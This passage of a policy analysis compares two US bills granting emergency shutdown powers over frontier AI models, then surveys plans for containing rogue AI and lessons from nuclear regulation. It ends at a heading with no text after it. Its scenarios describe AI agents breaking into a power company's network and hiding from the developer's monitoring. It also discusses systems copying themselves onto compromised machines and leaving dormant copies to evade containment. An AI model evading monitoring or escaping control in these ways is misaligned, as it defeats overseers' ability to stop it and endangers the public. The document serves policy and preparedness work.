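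The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also describes a graduated response, with measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. However, the bill's text only directs the secretary to consider requiring such measures, so developers may not have to build these controls. Any order must still be proportionate to the incident.

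Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is more precise about what an order covers. The secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or allow a use only if certain safeguards are in place. By default, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly adjusting the weights and renaming the model. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent clause.

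The fines may be too small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum daily fine for a single violation under either bill while still earning revenue from the model it refused to stop. The FRONTIER Act's stronger deterrent is a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to. It also requires a court to issue an injunction once the government shows a violation. The Kill Switch Act lets the government ask a court for relief but has no criminal penalty. There is also a grace period that is poorly suited to emergencies. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed when the government ordered its use.

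### One incident under both bills

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that cost $300 million in computing to train and earned $2 billion last year. Agents running on it for an engineering firm find passwords to an electricity company's control network, log in, and disguise their activity to evade the developer's monitoring. The power stays on. On 1 March the developer notices, freezes those agents and tells the government, but refuses to restrict the model any further because thousands of businesses use it.

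Under the Kill Switch Act, hiding from the monitoring is a covered incident even though nobody has been harmed. After consulting the other officials, the homeland security secretary could order the developer the same day to suspend every account that gives agents access to outside networks. The developer would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could petition the secretary until 3 March, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the petition would count as refused if the secretary had not answered by 8 March. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April. If it lost, the order would have no end date, and the bill has no rule on when the secretary must lift it.

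Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would first face a harder question, which is whether the model is still dangerous. Cutting off a region's electricity could well kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the break-in was a cyberattack that no human was supervising. But the developer has already frozen the agents responsible and would say that the danger has passed. The secretary would need grounds for expecting other copies of the model to act the same way as those agents. With those grounds, the secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect on 1 March, without notice if the secretary explained in writing why there was no time to give it. Congress would have to receive a copy of the order within three days.

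The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on that day and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on 10 April. The government would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired on 15 April. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

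Ten days of noncompliance could cost the developer $200 million under the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation could cost $100 million, and executives could also face prison.

If the developer had not released the model and the agents had instead been taking part in an internal test, the dates under the FRONTIER Act would be the same, because section 8 covers development and internal use. There would probably be no order under the Kill Switch Act.

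### What each bill would miss

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The purpose is sensible, since developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so the exclusion might cover it. The bill's posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have that case in mind. A government lawyer could argue that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not one. The developer would answer that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, has no such condition.

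The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, a model released in January would have no revenue from the year before and so would fall outside the law in its first months, when its developer knows least about it. A court might read the term more broadly. The secretary can revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so a rule could close both gaps. But the secretary cannot revise the definition of a covered incident, and only Congress could remove the testing exclusion.

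Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two events, the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The second is also a poor match for the bill, because the government could issue an order only after an incident, and an ability to hack is not an incident. One of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would empower the government to act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the text, however, a credible risk matters only for the ladder of measures that developers might have to be able to carry out, not for the government's own power to issue an order.

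The FRONTIER Act handles Anthropic's case better, because help with a cyber weapon is one of its listed dangers. It handles the Hugging Face break-in badly for a different reason. The harm was limited, so a secretary would have struggled to find an impending risk of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If both bills had been in force in July, quite possibly neither would have supported an order.

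A lower FRONTIER threshold would cover such cases but would also make it easier to suspend a model without good reason. A second, milder power for use before an emergency is probably the better solution. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, said its main request for improvement was tools to push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Private assessors licensed under the bill could alert the secretary to an imminent risk, but section 8 has no provision for a serious risk that is not yet imminent. An order to fix a weakness within 30 days, for instance, would cost a developer far less than a suspension and would need less proof.

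Section 8 binds only federal officials. The FRONTIER Act restricts state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not on emergency shutdowns. California could apparently create its own shutdown power, and a developer might then face two governments that disagree about the same incident.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government has already restricted frontier models once without a law designed for the purpose, when the Commerce Department placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Lieu's office says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems" because their hacking capabilities were so advanced.

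Export law is an awkward tool for restricting a dangerous model because it only controls which technology may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. A model that can break into computers is also dangerous when an American criminal uses it, or when its own agents misbehave in a US data centre. An export restriction can still work somewhat like a shutdown order, because a company that cannot reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to close the service to everybody. But that effect depends on how well the company can identify its customers, not on how dangerous the model is.

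The procedure is also a problem. The main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that applies to other agencies. The act does not require a finding of catastrophic risk before the government restricts a model, or set conditions for lifting the restriction. In June the restrictions were temporary because the government chose to end them. In the department's defence, export controls were available immediately, and it would have had no power to act while waiting for Congress.

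Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds, even one from the president, would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But an official could still use export law by citing a more ordinary national-security concern, and the developer would have to prove that the stated reason was not the real one.

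The same clause creates a conflict between the two bills. It bars such restrictions under any other law unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, the homeland security secretary could lose the power to issue orders in the most dangerous cases. A cross-reference would fix this, but Congress would first have to decide which department should lead.

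### Shutting down the data centre instead

An amendment proposed in the UK Parliament would provide for emergency shutdowns of data centres. This helps when a model's developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or has lost track of copies of the model, because the operator of a data centre in the UK has a known address and can turn off machines without the developer's help.

Shutting down a data centre is also much less precise than ordering a developer to shut down a model. A large data centre may serve hundreds of unrelated customers, and cutting its power to stop one model would stop their work too. An order limited to particular machines would avoid most of this disruption, but only if the operator knew which customers were running which models. Copies in other countries would keep running. A government therefore needs power over data centres mainly as a backup, for when an order to the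 developer has failed or there is no developer to address.

### The case against emergency powers

The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. A few months before the bills appeared, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon after questioning how the military was using its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). A defence department in such a dispute has allies in the cabinet, and both bills give the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement.

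The two bills have different weaknesses against this kind of misuse. The Kill Switch Act has a loose trigger and its orders have no end date, although the company can go to court at once. The FRONTIER Act has a strict trigger and expiry dates, but until a final order exists, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A secretary could suspend a model in the week of its release, let the order lapse after 45 days and never have to defend it before a judge. The hearing is only a partial safeguard, because the secretary appoints the officer who conducts it. A better law would combine the FRONTIER Act's strict trigger and expiry dates with court review within days.

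Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that the June controls show what a government does without one. Refusing to create an emergency power leaves officials with older laws that have fewer safeguards, and a hostile administration can already use those. A statute that required written reasons, deadlines and reports to Congress would make misuse more visible, and would also make it harder if the statute were the only permitted route.

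Officials may also fail to use the power when they should. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump in September called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary serving a president with that view may never find an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the evidence. Neither bill would require the secretary to act or to explain a decision not to. Requiring the secretary to answer a formal warning in writing within a few days would be a modest remedy.

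Another objection is that a shutdown could do more harm than the model. If hospitals, banks or electricity companies have built a model into their work, stopping it suddenly may endanger people who have nothing to do with the incident. The Kill Switch Act requires the government to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act allows orders narrow enough to leave a hospital's access alone, but section 8 doesn't require the secretary to weigh the disruption. It should, because an official deciding in a hurry may not know who depends on the model.

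The third objection is that attackers could exploit the switch. If one command can stop a model everywhere, a hostile state that gains control of it can take down every service that depends on the model. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate. Under both bills, officials would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, rather than operate the switch themselves. A company that runs a model on its own machines also already needs a way to turn it off. Requiring several people to approve a full shutdown and keeping the controls off ordinary company networks would reduce the risk further.

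A forged order may be the easier attack. Staff who receive an urgent order that appears to come from the government may comply before checking who sent it, because defying a real one carries a fine of $20 million a day. The department and each developer can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on named contacts and a way to confirm orders over a second channel, and by practising the procedure. An attacker could also provoke a genuine incident, for example by tricking a rival country's model into misbehaving in public, so that the government restricts the model or shuts it down. Partial orders are the best protection against this, because an attacker has little to gain if only one customer loses access.

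## Responding when a system is beyond its developer's reach

An emergency order is useful only if someone can carry it out. If a thief is running stolen weights abroad, or a model has started copies of itself on machines it broke into, the developer can't switch the system off. The government then has to cut off the computers, networks or electricity that both the system and other people depend on.

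No government has yet had to respond to an AI system beyond its developer's reach. Almost everything written about how to do so rests on analysis alone, and the nearest thing to a test is a set of tabletop exercises RAND ran in 2025. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on the US government's ability to detect and respond to such threats, borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. Later proposals mostly follow the stages computer security teams use: detect, verify and contain the incident, then remove the threat and recover.

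### Detection and verification

A developer that has lost a system no longer receives its logs, so someone else will probably see the first signs, such as a cloud company with a customer it can't identify. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting loss of control, and that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. Tracking is the most useful of these once a system has escaped, because it doesn't depend on the developer and a frontier model needs a lot of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Staff who can read a model's reasoning may spot these, but outsiders will find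 them much harder to see.

The RAND team asks developers to write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It also wants developers, government testing institutes and the relevant departments to coordinate across sectors and borders. A national response also needs its own trigger, which could be evidence that copies of a model are running at two or more organisations that never agreed to host it.

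Verification means confirming that an AI system is responsible and that nobody is directing it, and finding out roughly where it is running. RAND's exercises suggest that this matters a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

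In the exercises, the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore start a conflict with a country whose help was needed. The players also identified steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Governments can take these steps before confirming who was responsible, which makes them the most practical result of the exercises.

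In every session the players also looked for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so and said the country had no plan for such a crisis. The sessions are useful evidence about what advisers would ask for, although by RAND's count only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They don't show how quickly anyone could identify a rogue AI, because the scenario revealed the cause after a week.

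### Gruetzemacher's framework

Once the government knows what it is dealing with, it has to choose a measure, and Gruetzemacher offers the most detailed scheme for doing so. He builds on *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, and first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is worth having only if control can be regained. For scenarios where it can't, the only useful work is to change physical systems and institutions beforehand so that regaining control would be costly rather than impossible.

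He then divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, which call for deliberate escalation, and accidental ones, which call for circuit-breakers. The accidental cases include a society that over the years becomes too dependent on AI to turn it off. A circuit-breaker seems unlikely to help in that case, because there is no obvious moment to trip it and tripping it would stop services that people need.

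Finally, he sorts containment measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre, Class 1 measures seriously restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut much of it down.

| Class | Against an adversarial system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
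| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is probably large, because Gruetzemacher expects a system that has spread beyond one data centre will rarely be in only two or three. The most urgent case in his scheme is a capable system that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable machines. Responders may have little time before narrow measures can no longer work.

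Class 2 could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humans are about to lose power over events, and he requires extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. He admits that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. His framework also leaves out detection and verification, and he acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. This is a serious gap because the choice between automatic and deliberate measures depends on which it is.

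### Why containment must outlast the threat

If responders reconnect a network while a working copy of the system remains, the threat returns and the country has gone through a shutdown that only delayed it. An adversarial system might also have learned from its failed attempt, and Gruetzemacher warns that it could leave dormant copies that restart once responders ease the measures.

Removal is easier after an accident, when it may only require closing the channel the agents used to coordinate. Even then, he suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. Against an adversary, the surest method is to leave the measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks. He doubts that anyone would accept the cost of either unless the damage was already close to existential.

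In practice, nobody will be able to prove that the last copy is gone, but responders could still bring services back in stages. They could restore electricity while networks stay disconnected, then reconnect one region at a time using rebuilt machines, watching each region for a few days. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin while a system is contained but not yet eliminated, though he expects recovery to be harder in that case.

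He would restore government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains first, and would judge the recovery partly by whether it leaves society free to change course. A recovery that concentrated power would fail that test. This could happen if officials may keep emergency control until the threat has gone, because they can always say that it hasn't. Orders that expire unless someone renews them with fresh evidence limit this risk without forcing anyone to reconnect too soon.

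### Global measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might in theory take quickly and alone against a system that has already spread around the world. It considers only a system that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses. Data centre buildings might shield the computers inside, while the electricity grid people rely on could be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.

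A global internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. It would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has few central points of failure and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these more likely to work, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres to run on. The tools are also highly speculative. One powerful enough to win might need as much independence as the system it was chasing, so the government could lose control of it too.

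Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because the remedies are so poor. His preliminary analysis deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better wherever responders can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to the global last resort, not to the narrower measures in Classes 0 and 1.

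### When cutting the networks pays

Vermeer describes the costs of these measures but doesn't estimate them in dollars, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that cutting a country's networks would cost $30 billion, that the government fears $1 trillion of harm, and that the measure would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The break-even rule for a developer's own stop applies here too, except that only half the harm, or $500 billion, counts as preventable. Dividing $30 billion by $500 billion gives 6%, so cutting the networks is worthwhile only if the probability of the harm without action is above 6%.

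The answer is very sensitive to the guesses behind it. The table changes one at a time.

| Guess changed | Probability above which cutting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Shutdown costs $10 billion | 2% |
| Shutdown costs $300 billion | 60% |
| Harm is $100 billion | 60% |
| Harm is $10 trillion | 0.6% |
| Measure works 10% of the time | 30% |
| Measure works 90% of the time | 3.3% |

Errors in the three guesses also multiply. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.75% to 48%. An official's estimate that the risk is "about 10%" would then do very little to settle whether the risk is above the threshold.

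The cost is probably the guess most likely to be too low, because the networks have to stay down until responders have removed the threat. At $10 billion a day, $30 billion covers three days of shutdown. If removal takes a month, the cost is $300 billion and the threshold rises to 60%. After 50 days the shutdown costs $500 billion, as much as it could be expected to save even if the harm were certain. The daily cost would probably rise too, as shops and hospitals ran out of supplies.

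A failed shutdown can also make things worse by cutting off responders' own communications. If failure increased the harm by half, the threshold in the original example would double to 12%.

Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule of using a class of measures once an incident has caused roughly as much damage as those measures would. In the example, that means acting at $30 billion. But a measure that does $30 billion of damage and works half the time is worth using only if it can prevent at least $60 billion of harm, even when that harm is otherwise certain. Past damage also matters only as evidence of what comes next, since a shutdown cannot undo it. If a system is spreading quickly, waiting for $30 billion in damage could mean acting far too late.

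False alarms make the decision even harder. Suppose the chance of such an incident in any month is one in 1,000, and national monitoring would catch nine in ten incidents but also raise a false alarm in 2% of months without one. After an alarm, the probability that the danger is real would be only about 4%, so the government should not cut the networks. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the probability would be about 8%, and the government should cut them.

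Even at that lower rate, acting on every alarm would cause a needless national shutdown about every eight years, or eleven needless shutdowns for each real incident caught. All twelve shutdowns would cost about $360 billion and prevent $500 billion of harm on average, so the policy would be worthwhile on these figures. But voters would probably not accept a second needless shutdown.

A second check helps a great deal. If a check confirms nine in ten real incidents but only one in ten false ones, its confirmation would raise the 4% chance that the alarm is real to about 29%. Cutting the networks would then make sense even if waiting for the check had halved the chance of success, which raises the threshold for acting to 12%. The check has to use different evidence from the first alarm, because a system that has tampered with one set of logs could otherwise mislead both.

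### Using an emergency system that already exists

Governments already make hurried decisions with poor information during floods and epidemics, so they could add AI to their existing emergency plans. China has begun to do this. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee also issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, which use four levels of severity.

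China's emergency law divides a response into four phases. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each:

- In prevention and preparedness, developers would adopt safety policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and set up channels for warning the authorities.
- In monitoring and early warning, developers would test their models regularly, while authorities and computing providers would watch for signs of an AI copying itself.
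- In response and rescue, developers would restrict or suspend dangerous models, and computing providers could withdraw the hardware that a rogue system needs.
- In recovery and reconstruction, organisations would investigate without assigning blame, revise their policies and rehearse past incidents.

The advantage is that the emergency system already assigns responsibilities and has ways to mobilise resources, and officials have used it in real disasters. They have not used it against an AI that resists. The proposal is also strongest on the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention than in emergency response. Most of their response measures need a developer or computing provider that still controls its machines. They add that existing Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

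In early 2026, after an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. This was a mild test of how fast the authorities could act, since they were dealing with users who could follow instructions. Stopping an agent that nobody controls is much harder.

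### Resilience or better shutdown tools

A government with a limited budget can invest in stopping a rogue system or in coping without the services the government would have to cut. Several RAND researchers support the second approach, resilience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that avoiding disaster should take priority over either winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

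In the example, improving shutdown tools at first looks more valuable than providing backup services. If the probability of harm is 10%, cutting the networks has an expected net benefit of $20 billion. Backup services that halved the cost of the shutdown would raise that to $35 billion, while a tool that always worked would raise it to $70 billion. A tool that raised the success rate from 50% to 65% would be worth as much as the backups.

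But nobody knows how to build a global tool that reliable, and no test could show that it would work against an adversary more capable than any before it. A hospital, by contrast, can test its backup systems on an ordinary weekend. Backups also reduce the harm from a failed shutdown or a false alarm, and they are useful in storms and attacks by people. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they expect the country to get through it.

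He also claims that resilience could deter a system from attempting to take over by making it less sure of success. That depends on the system weighing its chances as a cautious strategist would, and there is little evidence that it would do so.

The backup networks and power supplies that make a hospital resilient can also keep a rogue AI system running, and redundancy is one reason the internet is so hard to shut down. Manual operation avoids this problem, since the ability to run a water plant by hand is of no use to a rogue AI. Manual operation is expensive, though, because companies have to keep people trained for work that computers normally do.

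Some investments serve both purposes. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power systems keep a physical shutdown under human control that no one could bypass over a computer network, and that robots stop working unless people periodically renew their authorisation. Such measures could make an otherwise impossible response possible, though still very costly. He concedes that experts would have to work out the details and that it's unclear which organisation could manage the effort.

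The first priority should probably be manual operation and backups for essential services, followed by the ability to shut down particular data centres and networks. Global tools are a much lower priority. Authenticated communications also belong at the start, because every other measure depends on people being able to trust the instructions they receive. Players in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue AI could have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Governments, network operators and power companies would then need separate equipment and a way to confirm who is speaking. They have to distribute both in advance, because they could not do so safely over a compromised network.

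## What nuclear safety regulators do, and what carries over to AI

Someone has to prepare emergency measures years in advance and check that companies could carry out their part. Nuclear regulators have done this kind of work for half a century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, which generate about 20% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The NRC has published fairly frank accounts of how it decided what counts as safe enough.

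### Splitting promotion from regulation

The NRC exists because its predecessor had two conflicting jobs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s argued that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

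President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The NRC took over civilian safety regulation. A separate agency, now the Department of Energy, took over promoting nuclear power and developing nuclear weapons (NRC, *Governing Legislation*).

This lesson also applies to AI. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over models to the Commerce Department, which also works to help American business. The conflict would be milder than the AEC's because Commerce does not build AI models, but using those powers would still require the secretary to suspend a product the department wants exported.

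### Licences and inspectors

Traditionally, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. It can also apply for a combined licence that covers both steps, or get the site approved first with an early site permit. At each stage the applicant has to show that the plant will be safe enough, so the NRC never has to prove that it's dangerous. An early refusal also costs the company much less than one after the plant is finished.

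The length of a review depends on how much is new. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes the hearing rules that the NRC published on 3 November 2026. Under these rules, contested applications for new reactors that don't rely on an approved design will usually follow an 18-month schedule. Licence renewals usually get 12 months, and the narrowest applications go on an expedited track.

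A plant that follows the rules is presumed to give the public "adequate protection", a legal standard that Congress never defined. But the NRC can demand more than its rules require if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, according to its 2025 history of the standards, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

Each plant typically has two resident inspectors, and other NRC staff visit throughout the year. They check, for example, that valves close, pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*).

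The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The total includes the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had not yet restarted. Results this good could mean that the plants are excellent or that the grading is lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has long suspected leniency. In an undated post, *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, it complained that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire protection rules that the NRC adopted in 1981.

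### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several barriers, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. A reactor's fuel sits in sealed metal tubes inside a steel vessel, with a containment building around it. Regulators also favour sites away from large populations and require emergency plans in case every physical barrier fails.

The approach dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody could calculate how likely an accident was. Engineers assumed unfavourable conditions, worked out the worst consequences of certain hypothetical accidents, and designed the plant to withstand them. Plants kept these barriers even after engineers could calculate the likelihood of an accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, worried that a plant could have excellent protection for its core but barely adequate containment. It therefore wanted separate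 targets for preventing an accident and for limiting its effects.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of parts and the sequences of events that lead to harm. US reactors had no such method until the NRC published its Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. An analyst starts with something that can go wrong, asks whether each safety system in turn would work, and multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends with a damaged core. Adding the results for all those paths gives the plant's core damage frequency.

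Suppose that a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage along this path is:

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per year

But a flood can disable both generators at once. If the second generator fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the result is 1/100,000 per year, five times as high. Much of the analyst's work is finding shared causes like this one.

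The NRC's advisers described the method's limits in 1987. Failure data vary and may not apply to the plant in question, engineers understand some physical processes imperfectly, and the list of accident paths is never complete. The NRC also left sabotage out of the draft safety goals it tried out from 1983, because it had no basis for measuring that risk. In 1990 all the commissioners agreed that how well a company runs its plant is vital to safety, but recognised that they could not quantify it in the same way.

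### The safety goals and the 1 in 10,000 benchmark

In August 1986 the NRC adopted two general goals: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. It backed these with two numerical objectives.

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
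- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first objective works out at 5 in 10 million.

These objectives are hard to apply directly, because an analyst has to follow each accident through to the deaths it causes. A simpler measure is how often the core is damaged. The drafts of 1982 and 1983 included a limit of one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, but the commissioners left it out of the final statement in 1986. They brought it back in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the rules on accident prevention. It isn't a licensing requirement, because they thought the calculations were too uncertain.

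For 94 reactors, the benchmark allows 94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 core damage events a year, or roughly one a century. The chance of at least one such event in 30 years would be about 25% if every plant only just met the benchmark, and lower if some did better. Core damage can occur without hurting anyone. If the containment fails in one case out of ten, the limit the advisory committee recommended, a large release would happen about once in 1,000 years.

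However, a limit on the risk per reactor doesn't limit the total risk. President Trump wants US nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. With four times as many reactors of the same size, the benchmark would allow one core damage event about every 27 years.

Experience alone can't confirm that plants meet the benchmark. Since 1979, US power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core melt. Even if the true rate were twice the benchmark, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no melts in that time. Regulators therefore depend on calculations based on the failure rates of individual parts, which break often enough for those rates to be measured.

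### Emergency plans and orders to shut down

A nuclear plant's operator has to place an emergency in one of four classes, using conditions agreed in advance, and declare it within 15 minutes of the evidence becoming available. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Around large plants, the authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles, and within about 50 miles they prepare to keep contaminated food and water from reaching anyone. Every two years, the operator and local authorities rehearse their response while federal officials evaluate the exercise.

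The NRC can suspend a licence or order a plant to shut down, and the order can take effect before any hearing. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, although there had been no accident. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The NRC didn't need to find an imminent catastrophic risk at Peach Bottom, because a company may run a reactor only under a licence and must meet its conditions. A secretary acting under the FRONTIER Act would need to find such a risk, so licensing makes it much easier to act early. The NRC can also demand more than its rules require, which is close to the milder power that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

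### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima taught

On 28 March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of one reactor's core. There was no major release of dangerous radiation. The accident grew out of small equipment failures, which regulators had not taken seriously enough. Afterwards, the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning, and how people and machines work together.

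The industry also set up its own inspection body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

Three conditions helped INPO. Every company knew that an accident at one plant could close them all. Most sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little reason to hide good practice from one another. The NRC could also step in if peer pressure failed. AI developers share the first condition, because a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets, so a similar body for AI would need its own technical staff. So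 far, it would also have no equivalent of the NRC behind it.

In Japan, the regulator was too close to the industry. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out backup power, and three reactors melted down. The operator's staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, could reach the site, but the company had not acted on the result. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the disaster followed years of collusion between the government and the operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reached much the same conclusion in 2012. The regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. Japan replaced that regulator with an independent agency.

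### Did regulation stop new reactors?

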